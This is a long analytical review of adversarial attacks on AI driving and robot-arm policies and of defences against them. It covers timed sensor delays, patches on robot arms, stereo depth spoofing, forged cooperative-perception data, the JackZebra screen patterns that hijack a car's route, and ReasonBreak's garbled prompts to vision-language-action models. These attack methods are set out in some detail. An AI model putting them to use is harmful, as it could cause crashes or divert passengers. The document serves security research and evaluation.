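Such a sparse reward slows learning because most decisions appear to have no consequence. Xiong and Chang therefore update the choice of input only from steps with an attack. They also end training episodes soon after the budget runs out. They trained the attacker for 800,000 steps against a fixed driving policy.

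For this adaptive attack, the attacker must know what the policy would do with undisturbed data, even at steps where the attacker disturbs the data, and needs a very large number of practice drives. An outsider who only watches the car would have neither that knowledge nor those drives, although Xiong and Chang call the attack black-box.

### Collision rates and the number of attacks

The main targets were three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Xiong and Chang call two of them PPO and SAC, after their training methods. The third, DARRL, uses a method meant to resist disturbed observations. All three drove in dense traffic in CARLA's Town 2. A fourth target came from *VLM-RL* (2024), a project that uses a vision-language model in training.

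The comparison included random delays to one input, random delays to both inputs together, and another learned attacker that chose when to add an adversarial perturbation to the image. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, then the average number of attacks per episode.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
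| Random delay, one input | 4.0% (29.5) | 4.0% (29.8) | 4.4% (29.8) | 0% (30.0) |
| Random delay, both inputs | 12.0% (28.9) | 5.2% (29.7) | 6.8% (29.5) | 2% (29.9) |
| Learned image attack | 16.8% (29.4) | 16.8% (29.5) | 32.2% (28.9) | 2% (30.0) |
| STA | 35.6% (24.2) | 18.2% (25.6) | 18.6% (26.1) | 62% (27.0) |

Random delays to one input affected most of the steps in an episode but did little harm. These policies can apparently handle half-outdated data at random moments. The learned delays were much more effective, so an attack's frequency alone is a poor measure of its danger.

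STA caused more than twice as many collisions as the image attack against PPO. The difference against SAC was 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to mean much with about 250 episodes per setting. The image attack was clearly stronger than STA against DARRL. This is surprising because DARRL is meant to resist such attacks, but Xiong and Chang trained their version on undisturbed data, which may have weakened it.

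They attribute the collisions to disagreement between the two inputs, but their own baselines give some reason to doubt this. Delaying both inputs together keeps them consistent with each other, yet it caused more collisions than delaying one for all three main policies. Old data may harm these policies even when the inputs agree, unlike the tracker that Shahriar and colleagues tested. However, the comparison is not fair, because delaying both inputs also replaces twice as much data.

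Against PPO, STA used 17.8% fewer attacks than the image attack, 24.2 per episode instead of 29.4. Part of this reduction comes from STA's success in causing crashes, because a crash ends the episode and leaves the remaining attacks unused. If every episode without a collision used all 30 attacks, crashes came after an average of about 14 attacks under STA and about 26 under the image attack. STA would then have caused crashes sooner, but not necessarily used fewer attacks in the episodes where it failed. The limit of 30 attacks in 50 steps was also generous, and the results do not show whether the attacker could succeed with three.

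Xiong and Chang expect numerical data to be the more vulnerable kind of input, because speed affects the commands directly, but they did not break the attacks down by input or show how often the attacker chose each one. Testing a learned attacker that always delayed the same input would have shown how much the choice matters.

#### The vision-language policy

The fourth policy gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Here STA could delay only images, so it only had to learn when to delay them. It caused collisions in 62% of episodes, compared with 0 to 2% for random delays of the same length.

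This result is weak evidence about driving models that use language to decide where to go. In the published *VLM-RL* design, the vision-language model is used only during training, where it computes a reward by comparing images of the road with phrases that describe safe driving or a collision. A small policy network then drives the car, using a simplified view from above, the car's speed and controls, and the next 15 waypoints. Xiong and Chang mention a text instruction that stays fixed during each episode, but the published policy has no such input, so it is unclear whether they changed the design.

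The reported statistics also contain an error. For random delays to one input, the average number of attacks is 30.00, the maximum allowed, with a variance of 0.31, a figure that also appears in the results for PPO. If the average equals the maximum, the variance should be zero. The difference between 62% and 2% is too large to be explained by such an error, but that difference needs to be confirmed on other policies.

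Irregular delays may also be harder to detect than constant ones. Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that, much like AD², compares the camera with the lidar over three successive messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant. When the delay was random, it scored 0.92 and 0.88, because some of the disturbed data still matched by chance. STA's delays are irregular too, since the attacker switches them on and off, but Xiong and Chang did not test them against a detector.

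## What happens after a brief attack ends

The intermittent camera attacks and the delays recurred during a drive, and the researchers scored the drive as a whole. Those scores don't measure how a planner behaves once its data are accurate again. To measure recovery, researchers have to end the attack permanently at a known moment and observe what happens next. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Patch Removal*, using simulated robot arms rather than cars. Their study is relevant here because it separates the direct effect of a patch from the effect of the position the machine is in when the patch is removed.

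### Robot arms after the patch disappears

The main policy in the study, OpenVLA-OFT, is a vision-language-action model for robots. It takes a written instruction and images from two cameras, and outputs eight small arm movements lasting 0.4 seconds together. Then it takes new images and computes the next eight. The tasks came from two sets in LIBERO, a benchmark in which an arm handles everyday objects.

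The adversarial patch covered about 5% of each image. When it stayed in the images for the whole task, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on the LIBERO-Long set and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal.

To measure recovery, the researchers saved the simulation's state at several moments during the attack. From each saved state, they removed the patch and let the same policy continue with accurate images and its remaining steps. A run counted as recovered if the policy finished the task within those steps. They measured time from when the patch first changed the movements clearly more than a meaningless patch would, twice in a row. On LIBERO-Long, this typically happened 2.9 seconds into the task.

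The benchmark's standard snapshot of the state omitted the gripper's internal command, the latest camera images and the placement of some fixtures, so a resumed run could differ from the original even without an attack. The team added the missing data and checked that each resumed run repeated the original movements exactly.

An arm might fail after an attack simply because something covered part of its view, or because it had made large errors for a while. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the attack with a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place, and with two kinds of run that had no patch but received errors as large as those the attack had caused:

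error size = (1/D) Σ |aᵢ(with patch) − aᵢ(without patch)|

Here aᵢ is one of the D numbers that describe a movement. The added error took a new random direction every cycle in some runs and kept a single random direction throughout in the others. The table gives the share of runs that recovered.

| Tasks, and time since the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Equal error, one direction | Equal error, changing direction | Meaningless patch |
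|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, 0 s | 78% | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| LIBERO-Long, 0.4 s | 71% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| LIBERO-Long, 0.8 s | 65% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| LIBERO-Long, 2 s | 36% | 87% | 90% | 96% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 0 s | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 0.4 s | 93% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 0.8 s | 75% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 2 s | 39% | 85% | 93% | 93% |

The policy finished all of these runs when undisturbed, so it had enough steps left to finish. After two seconds on LIBERO-Long, the gap between the adversarial patch and an equal-sized error in one direction was 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). The gap appeared in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

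An older version of the policy, which outputs its movements differently, did even worse. Two seconds after the patch took effect, it recovered in 3% of runs, compared with 42% after a meaningless patch. The two versions share most of their network, though, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Why accurate images were not enough

Every failed run ended because the policy ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. On LIBERO-Long, the attacked arm bumped into things more often, touching the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 0.5 without a patch. On LIBERO-Goal, it touched almost nothing and still recovered poorly. Once the patch was gone, the policy received accurate images again, but the arm was in a position from which it could not finish in time. More time might have let some of these runs succeed, but the researchers did not test this.

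Compounding error is a likely reason, since the attack may have moved the arm to positions that are rare in the training data. The toy car does not have this problem because it corrects the same fraction of any offset, regardless of size.

It is less clear why equally large errors did so much less harm. On LIBERO-Long, the direction of the patch's errors had an average similarity of 0.81 from one cycle to the next, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.37 for a meaningless patch. But errors with a single fixed direction were even more consistent, and the arm usually recovered from them. Perhaps the patch's errors cancelled the policy's corrections, whereas an error in a random direction leaves most of the correction intact. Wu and colleagues did not test this and say they have not identified the mechanism.

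Even without an attacker, a longer disturbance can do more harm after it ends. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated robot arm for different lengths of time and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed its task afterwards.

The ARB4WM tests on simulated robots also included attacks that stopped halfway through an episode. For the most robust agent, these lowered the score by an average of 0.22 compared with random noise, while attacks that began halfway lowered it by 0.15. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's memory, which carries early errors into later decisions. The robot's position also carries over, and its effect cannot be separated from that of memory using the scores.

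### The cost of a late response

Wu and colleagues also tested how much less effective a defence is when it starts late. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that helps the policy choose the right movement despite a patch. They switched the adapter on either 0.4 or 2 seconds after the patch took effect, and left the patch in view.

With the early start, the arm completed 47% of the LIBERO-Long runs and 88% of the LIBERO-Goal runs. With the late start, it completed 21% and 39%. The undefended policy completed 8% and 21%. Two simpler ways of training on patched images gave similar results at both start times, so the 1.6-second delay affected completion rates far more than the choice among these methods.

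The samples are small, with 26 LIBERO-Long and 28 LIBERO-Goal runs for each trained copy of the adapter. The patch stayed in view, so the experiment measured a policy that had learned to resist it, not one that had regained accurate images. The experiment also assumed that something would switch the adapter on at the right moment. A real defence would first have to detect the attack, and detection time would be part of the delay.

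### Few driving tests switch an attack off

Very few driving studies appear to end an adversarial attack and then measure the vehicle's return to its lane or route. Gao's group came close with half-second plan replacements, but they changed the plan directly instead of deceiving a sensor.

In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) varied the length of an attack on a scale-model car that had to stop at a stop sign. Just after the car had steadily detected the sign, they covered it with an adversarial patch. The car failed to stop properly in 50% of attempts when the patch lasted half a second, 90% when it lasted one second and 100% when it lasted three. After the half-second attack, the car could often still detect the sign and brake in time.

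The patch had to cover at least 90% of the sign, which is close to hiding it altogether. When it covered 30 or 60%, the detector still found the sign often enough for the car to stop every time. The results are therefore better evidence of how long this car could manage without seeing the sign than of how it recovers from a misleading plan.

Adding a lidar check raised the number of proper stops under attack from 5 to 24 out of 30. The check compares the camera's distance estimate with the lidar and corrects the estimate when the two disagree. Most of the remaining failures came from three-second patches, which lasted longer than the correction could compensate for.

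### When braking itself is the danger

A car may also recover from an attack and still come to harm because its first response was dangerous. Braking, for example, risks a collision with the traffic behind. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road after a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) described a demonstration that used a stop sign shown for half a second on a television screen.

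The car stopped for the sign on the screen even though the sign had no depth for the car's other sensors to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the car was deliberately designed to treat a possible obstacle as real. This policy makes sense for a single decision, but it also means that one brief false image can stop the car.

A newer attack changes the apparent distance of a real object. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them, since closer points shift more. In a repeating pattern such as stripes, many points look alike, so the software may match the wrong ones and calculate a false distance.

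*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in standard matching algorithms, learned models and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The attack also worked in the CARLA simulator at speeds up to 40 km/h.

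*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving scenario in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Regular patterns such as a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. The team's defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false depths. This addresses the cause of the error, whereas more pictures of the same pattern would produce the same ambiguous matches.

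### False positions from another vehicle

Some experimental cars combine their own sensor data with data from nearby vehicles, which lets them see around obstacles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of those nearby vehicles. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by no more than half a metre in each frame, adjusting the shift as traffic moves.

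The receiving car's software amplifies these small errors. On recorded drives, three frames of false data produced a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which typically grew to an average error of 3 to 5 m in the tracked vehicle's forecast path. When the attacker could optimise against the forecasting model directly, the forecast path came within 3 m of the car in 25 to 46% of scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios in which the false forecast could become dangerous about a second after the last attacked frame.

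In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the researchers also made a vehicle in the next lane appear to cut in on 12 roads where the car normally drove without braking. The car braked unnecessarily on nine of them, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within a second. That is a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², firm but well short of full braking. In the worst case, the car slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road.

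In ten other tests, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be outside the lane. The car braked dangerously late in four of them. The attack cut its margin before impact from the normal 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5 seconds, and to 0.1 seconds in the worst case. At 22 km/h, a car travels 0.6 m in 0.1 seconds but needs 2.3 m to stop, even with full braking at 8 m/s². The car could therefore still crash even if new data showed the obstacle correctly at that point.

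The attacker altered only every other frame, and some attacks failed because accurate frames arrived in time. In one run, an unaltered frame again showed the stopped vehicle in the lane early enough for the car to brake safely. The attack also did not always work when the researchers repeated it on the same road. They do not state how long the false data lasted in the closed-loop tests, so the 52% loss of speed is good evidence of rapid harm but does not show how the car behaves after a brief attack.

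#### Detecting the false data

The researchers' defence, PoseGuard, first picks out objects whose forecast paths come close to the car's own. It then compares each object's position in the combined data with its position according to the car's own sensors. If the two positions differ, it compares the data that each vehicle contributed about that object. Older defences compare the vehicles' data across the whole scene, where such a small change is barely noticeable.

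PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs, including those where the car drove safely. On recorded drives, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it detected 58 to 84% of attacks in simulated data but only about half in real-world data. The older defences detected at most 13%.

Detection takes less than 5 milliseconds, which leaves time to act before the next plan. But Zhang and colleagues left the response for future work, so the 22 detections did not prevent any braking or crashes. The detector also relies on the attacker sending unusually strong signals to outweigh the honest vehicles. In single-frame tests on simulated data, it caught only 9 to 15% of attacks that used normal signal strength, though those attacks also moved the target less reliably.

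### Comparing attack, harm and recovery times

Whether a brief attack matters depends on three times. The first is how long the attack lasts. The second is how long the car takes to return to a safe course afterwards. The third is how long the wrong response can continue before harm becomes unavoidable. The car escapes if:

attack time + recovery time < time until harm is unavoidable

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with another car 15 m behind it. A half-second attack makes the first car brake at 8 m/s². The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and can brake equally hard. These figures are illustrative and ignore delays in the brakes.

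The first car has slowed to 16 m/s when the attack ends. If it releases its brakes immediately and accelerates at 2 m/s², it regains its original speed in two seconds. If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks from 15 m to 10 m.

A brief attack can cause a crash after it ends if the false obstacle stays on the tracking list for the two seconds that Jia and colleagues cited. A car that brakes for that long after the half-second attack comes to a complete stop. The car behind hits it at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h), 2 seconds after the braking began and 1.5 seconds after the attack ended.

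To avoid a collision, the first car has to release its brakes within about 1.4 seconds of starting to brake. This leaves 0.9 seconds after the attack ends, enough for nine new plans at ten a second. Those plans help only if the software stops treating the false obstacle as real. If the gap were 30 m instead of 15 m, the car behind would just stop in time, even if the first car braked to a standstill.

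Steering errors leave less time for recovery. The road patch moved OpenPilot to the edge of its lane in about 0.9 seconds, while the planners Gao's group tested often had not fully corrected a half-metre displacement after three seconds. These times come from different systems on different roads, but they suggest that a planner can be steering back towards the middle of the lane and still not get there in time.

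## JackZebra: an attacker who corrects for the car's corrections

A car may recover once an attack ends, but *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo et al., 2026) describes an attack, called JackZebra, that continues for the whole drive and changes as the car responds. The attacker's vehicle drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows patterns on a screen mounted on its rear. The patterns affect the self-driving car's steering, and the attacker uses them to lead it along a different route to a destination the attacker chose.

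JackZebra depends on the car continuing to drive well, staying in its lane and stopping at red lights, so that a passenger in an unfamiliar city notices nothing wrong. Most of the attacks described so far aim instead to cause a crash, a lane departure or an unnecessary stop.

Parts of the idea are older than JackZebra. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) used a billboard to change the path of a car driven by an end-to-end network, but a car soon passes a billboard. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) put changing patches on a screen carried by another moving vehicle. JackZebra extends the attack over several intersections.

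### Why replanning is the main obstacle

Sun and colleagues see the car's continual replanning as their main problem. Every new plan draws on a new image and on the car's own route, so if a pattern fails at the wrong moment, the car may return to that route or crash. The road patch that misled OpenPilot had to work for about 0.9 seconds. The longest routes in the JackZebra tests averaged 175 m. At 8 m/s and ten plans a second, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance and makes about 220 plans.

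Replanning also helps the attacker, because no single false plan has to lead to the wrong address. Each pattern changes only the next few seconds of driving, and small errors in the same direction add up from plan to plan, as in the toy model.

The lead vehicle makes this easier because, when it matches the car's speed, its screen stays at roughly the same distance and changes angle mainly in turns, unlike a patch on a sign or on the road. The surroundings still change, and so does the direction in which the attacker wants the car to go.

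### Two feedback loops

The attacker prepares a small set of patterns before the drive, each meant to produce a particular steering direction. Where expectation over transformation averages over many views, Sun and colleagues look for a pattern that works in difficult conditions:

minimise over the pattern: [ maximise over changes to the surroundings and route data: L ]

L measures how far the planner's output is from the path the attacker wants. The inner search changes the background and the navigation data, within limits, to make the pattern fail. The outer search then improves the pattern under those conditions. The attacker changes the navigation data only during this preparation, since they cannot alter the car's GPS during the drive.

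"Worst case" here means the hardest conditions the search found, so the method does not guarantee that a pattern will work everywhere. The inner search also changes only the part of the image outside the pattern, so it leaves out effects such as a raindrop or a reflection that change how the pattern itself looks.

During the drive, a camera on the attacker's vehicle watches the car behind. The software estimates the car's distance and direction and compares its position with the attacker's route. It then calculates a steering correction:

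correction = −k₁ × (sideways distance from the attacker's route) − k₂ × (heading error relative to that route)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the attacker reacts to each error. The screen shows the pattern whose expected effect is closest to this correction. For example, if the car drifts left of the attacker's route, the screen switches to a pattern that steers it to the right.

This is the same kind of rule a car uses to stay in its lane, applied to a different route. Two feedback loops therefore act on the car, one correcting toward its own route and the other toward the attacker's.

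The toy model can represent this contest. Suppose the attacker wants the car to be a distance g from the middle of its lane and chooses the false reading according to how far the car still has to go:

b(t) = −h(g − e(t))

Here h is the strength of the attacker's reaction. The car settles at:

e = g × h / (1 + h)

If g is 1 m and h is 4, the car settles 0.8 m from the middle. It never quite reaches the attacker's target because its own corrections keep pulling it back.

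A fixed false reading of 0.8 m would hold the car in the same place, so feedback helps only when something disrupts the attack. If rain or glare halves the effect of the pattern, the fixed attack moves the car only 0.4 m. The adaptive attack still moves it 0.67 m, because the attacker sees that the car is lagging and increases the false reading. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance exactly how strongly the car will respond.

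Even with feedback, the attacker in the toy model needs a false reading as large as the car's distance from its original route to hold it there. If the attacker's route keeps diverging from the original one, the attacker will eventually need a larger effect than any pattern can produce. A real car differs from the model because, once it has entered the wrong street, its camera shows a normal lane there, and following that lane takes it further along the attacker's route.

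### Results on 39 routes

The first version of the study tested SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a front camera. SimLingo also receives the car's speed and navigation data, which can be GPS points or a command in words. It outputs one set of waypoints for the path and another for the speed.

Sun and colleagues took 13 routes from *Bench2Drive*, a CARLA benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) created because most tests of end-to-end planners were open-loop. For each route, they planned three false ones from the same starting point, with one, two or three intersections. At each intersection, the false route went in a different direction from the original. A hijacking counted as successful if the car came within about 6 m of the attacker's destination before time ran out.

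SimLingo reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 routes. In the table, route compliance is the average share of the false route that the car followed.

| Intersections | Average length | Successful hijackings | Route compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 m | 12 of 13 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 135 m | 12 of 13 | 93.7% |
| 3 | 175 m | 10 of 13 | 85.1% |
| All | 126 m | 34 of 39 | 91.4% |

In one successful run, SimLingo was supposed to turn left, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. As the vehicles approached the intersection, the car began to drift left. The screen switched to a pattern for a slight right correction, and the car went straight. The screen then returned to the pattern for driving straight.

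A revised version of the study added TCP, the agent that Wong and colleagues could not steer with a patch while its rules were active. TCP also reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Its steering compliance, a measure of how well its steering followed the attacker's, was 78.8% in the paper's text and 77.9% in a table.

The compliance figures for SimLingo contain a larger discrepancy. On the three-intersection routes, the cars followed the false route for an average of 173.6 m out of 175.4 m, or 99%, yet the reported average compliance is only 85.1%. Averaging the percentages from each run can give a different result from dividing the average distances, but a gap this large would require the failures to have occurred on extremely short routes. The 85.1% figure is easier to reconcile with three failures in 13 runs.

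### Why longer routes failed more often

Sun and colleagues think the success rate is lower on longer routes because the car's own navigation keeps directing it back to its original route, which makes hijacking harder as the car moves further away. This explanation is plausible, and the toy model predicts something similar, but their results provide little evidence for it.

The decline amounts to two routes. If the true success rates for one and three intersections were equal, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time. The 39 runs are also not fully independent, because they start from only 13 places.

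Attacks on longer routes would fail more often even if every intersection were equally difficult, because longer routes have more intersections. If the attacker succeeded at each intersection with a probability of 12 in 13, the rate on the shortest routes, the expected numbers of successes would be 12, 11 and 10 from the shortest routes to the longest. These are close to the observed 12, 12 and 10. The number of intersections could therefore explain the results without the pull toward the original route growing with distance.

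Two of the five failed runs ended when the software crashed, possibly because of a bug in CARLA or in the researchers' own code. The other three involved turns sharper than 90 degrees. In one, the attacker wanted the car to turn right by 135 degrees. The screen was already showing the pattern for the sharpest right turn, but the car could not turn far enough within the intersection, and both vehicles stopped. Software crashes and sharp turns are both more likely on longer routes.

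The car's own navigation may still have contributed to the failures in sharp turns by weakening the pattern's effect. But the attacker's vehicle could not complete the 135-degree turn either, partly because it had to stay in position ahead of the car. Repeating the test with a car whose own route included that turn would show whether the route or the turn's geometry caused the failure.

If successful runs count as nearly complete, the compliance percentages imply that the three failed runs on the longest routes covered only about 35 to 47% of the distance on average. Most of them probably failed at the first or second intersection. If the pull toward the original route grew steadily, we would expect more failures near the end.

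### Rain, low sun and traffic

For the weather tests, Sun and colleagues picked one false route at random and repeated it under different combinations of rain, cloud and sunlight. The car followed the whole route in all but three conditions: hard rain at noon, hard rain at sunset and a cloudy sunset. In each of these, it followed 55.4% of the route, which suggests that all three runs failed at the same place, where the attacker most needed the pattern to work.

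The researchers attribute the failures in hard rain to blur that hid the pattern's details. They think the attack failed at the cloudy sunset because the attacker's vehicle turned relative to the sun and the reflected light changed the colours on the screen. Both explanations fit how they prepared the patterns, since the inner search changed the surroundings but not the pattern itself. The reflection explanation is less convincing, because the attack worked at a clear sunset, when direct sunlight should be stronger.

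The attack also worked on this route in light, medium and heavy traffic. Sun and colleagues conclude that their patterns work regardless of the number of other vehicles, but one successful run at each traffic level on one route is weak evidence for that, particularly because the attacker's vehicle stays directly ahead and keeps other traffic out of that space.

### Would the car have followed anyway?

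The results in CARLA cannot show how much of the hijacking came from the patterns. Sun and colleagues report no simulated runs in which the lead vehicle drove the false route with a blank screen, a random pattern or one fixed pattern. Each of these controls would test a different part of the claim:

- With a blank screen, the test would show how often the car follows the vehicle ahead without any attack.
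- A random pattern would show whether any strange, bright display has the same effect. An unfamiliar image might make the planner rely more on the vehicle ahead and less on its route.
- With one fixed pattern, the test would show whether the attacker needs feedback at all. Even better would be to replay the sequence of patterns from a successful drive without watching the car, because this would keep the changing display and remove only the corrections.

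A car might follow the lead vehicle anyway. Imitation-trained planners learn from drives in which a car often follows another, and both usually go the same way. In these tests, the lead vehicle also matched the car's speed and stayed close ahead of it, so it may have hidden lane markings or the street the car was supposed to take.

Following the lead vehicle seems to explain only part of the result. Vehicles ahead of a car regularly turn onto other streets, and a planner that followed them all would rarely finish its own route. The weather tests also provide an unplanned control. At the cloudy sunset, the car had a clear view and the lead vehicle was still there, but the car stopped following the false route when the colours of the pattern changed. The lead vehicle alone was apparently not enough to keep the car on the false route, at least in this location.

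That evidence comes from a single drive, which differed in lighting as well as in the effect of the pattern, so it is a poor substitute for a run with the screen off in good weather. The researchers' tests with small physical cars did include a baseline without a patch, but those cars don't face the same traffic, intersections and lead vehicle as the agents in CARLA.

The comparison of driving quality has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues compared hijacked drives with normal drives along the same false routes and found the hijacked car, if anything, smoother. It braked hard an average of 44 times, compared with 97 without an attack. These figures probably count simulation steps, since a car could hardly make 97 separate hard stops in 126 m. The researchers attribute the difference to the vehicle ahead, which set a steady pace. A comparison with an ordinary lead vehicle would have isolated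 the effect of the attack.

The hijacked car ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, while the normal drives had no violations. In both failures, the car had stopped behind the attacker's vehicle and did not stop again at the sign. At a red light, the attacker switches off the screen and waits, which lets the car obey the light as usual. A stop sign requires finer control because the lead vehicle has to leave before the car behind makes its own stop.

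### Two different results for TCP

The TCP result appears to contradict the earlier finding that a GPS rule prevents a patch from steering the car, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wong and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of TCP | CARLA Leaderboard entry, CARLA 0.9.10 | Bench2Drive version, CARLA 0.9.15 |
| Pattern | Fixed in place | Changes in response to the car |
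| Vehicle ahead | Not part of the attack | Carries the pattern |
| Location | One straight road and one bend | Routes with one to three intersections |
| Success | Car leaves its lane or misses the turn | Car reaches the attacker's destination |
| Result | No success until the researchers disabled the rules | 34 of 39 routes |

Adaptivity, the most obvious difference, cannot explain the result by itself, because changing the pattern does not help once the GPS rule has overridden the network's waypoints. Adapting might even weaken the attack. The attacker responds to a lagging car with a stronger pattern, which moves the waypoints further from the GPS direction and makes the rule more likely to apply.

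If the Bench2Drive version had the same rule, the attack must have worked when the rule did not take over, or through a part of the agent that the rule did not control. The rule may also have been missing or had different settings. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

The location could have mattered a great deal, because the protection from the GPS rules probably varies along a road. Jaeger and colleagues found that steering toward GPS points resets accumulated errors each time the car comes near one. At 8 m/s, a car takes nearly four seconds to cover the average distance between points, which may give an attacker time to lead it into the wrong street. The next point on the original route may then be too far away for the rule to apply.

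An intersection also gives the network more than one reasonable path. The image may show three streets that a car could enter, and only the navigation data indicate the right one. On a straight road, a left turn conflicts with both the lane markings and the route. A pattern might therefore need less influence to change the network's choice of street than to send the car out of a marked lane. This is a conjecture, because neither study tested the same TCP version in both situations.

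An attacker might also get around the GPS rule through TCP's second branch, which outputs direct commands, because the rule checks only the waypoints. If the pattern changed those commands too, it could still affect the steering, particularly in turns, while the rule was correcting the waypoints.

This possibility also limits what we can conclude from the earlier experiment. When Wong and colleagues inserted a constant left turn, they did not report making the direct commands turn left as well. A pattern that misled both branches might therefore have had more effect than their inserted turn, even with the GPS rule active.

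Finally, the vehicle ahead may have made the agent easier to steer, or led it to the destination without much help from the patterns. The fixed patches in the earlier tests did not have this advantage. The 34 successes against TCP cannot be credited entirely to the adaptive attack until someone runs TCP behind the same vehicle with the screen off.

The experiments show that a GPS rule's success on two stretches of road does not guarantee that it protects TCP in general, but they leave open whether an adaptive pattern can defeat the rule while it is active. Researchers could test this by repeating the JackZebra drives with the rule on and off, and recording when it takes over and what each branch commands.

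## ReasonBreak: random text errors at every step of a reasoning driving model

The JackZebra attacker watched the car and chose each pattern to suit its position. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) instead garbled the written instructions of two driving models at random, with a new version at every step, and left the camera images clean. By the study's own measure, this attack pushed one model off course in 72% of simulated drives and the other in 48%. The effect should have been small if errors that differ from one replanning cycle to the next cancel out.

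### From images and text to a path

The study tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two vision-language-action models that NVIDIA has released openly. Each has about 10 billion parameters and generates a short explanation before it outputs a path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as teachers for training smaller models that run in cars, and lists a larger one, Alpamayo 2 Super, as the latest. The tested models are therefore research models, not the software of a car on sale.

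Alpamayo 1 receives four recent images from each of four cameras and the car's last 16 positions, a tenth of a second apart, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). It also receives a fixed text prompt, which contains no information about the road. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) gives the wording, which begins "You are a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions" and then asks for reasoning and a path.

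A large network processes all these inputs and writes the explanation. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and curvature and improves them in small steps, as *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model, describes:

new controls = old controls + δ × v(old controls, images, past motion, reasoning)

Here v is the direction of improvement the network has learned, and δ is the step size, normally 0.1. After ten steps, the controls give 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds. Because the starting values are random, the same input can lead to different paths. The action expert also uses the images and past motion directly, so the path doesn't have to follow the explanation.

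Alpamayo 1.5 was further trained with reinforcement learning. It also accepts navigation commands in ordinary language, such as "turn left in 200m" (NVIDIA, *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, 2026).

### Why garble the text?

Cars may get text from speech recognition or other software that makes mistakes, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues studied whether such mistakes could make a model drive unsafely. Their attacker can change capitalization, scramble words or alter characters, but cannot add new instructions. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

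The experiments fit this motivation only loosely. The main tests garbled the fixed prompt, which a car would store in its software rather than receive through a microphone. Speech recognition also tends to produce correctly spelled wrong words rather than scrambled letters. The closed-loop test generated a new mistake at every step, but a car would normally transcribe a spoken command once, so any mistake would stay the same in every cycle until the next command.

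Garbling Alpamayo 1.5's navigation commands was more realistic, because the commands could come from a passenger. In the open-loop test, this changed the path in 12.4% of cases, about as often as garbling the fixed prompt (11.5%). The paper gives no closed-loop results for navigation commands.

The prompt's spelling seemed to matter more than its instructions. With correctly spelled but malicious prompts, Alpamayo 1's average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 m, slightly lower than the 0.93 m with the ordinary prompt. Garbled words break into fragments that are rare in a model's training data, which may disrupt the model more than familiar words with a bad meaning.

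### Two tests with different rules

For the open-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried up to 100 garbled prompts on each of 195 recorded moments, stopping at the first that worked. An attack on the path worked if it increased the path's average distance from the one the human drove by more than 1 m. The search succeeded in 33.6% of cases for Alpamayo 1, after about 19 attempts on average, and in 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5, after about 22.

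The closed-loop test used 50 clips in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives. At each step, the model received one randomly garbled prompt and the car followed whatever plan resulted. This test produced the success rates of 72% and 48%.

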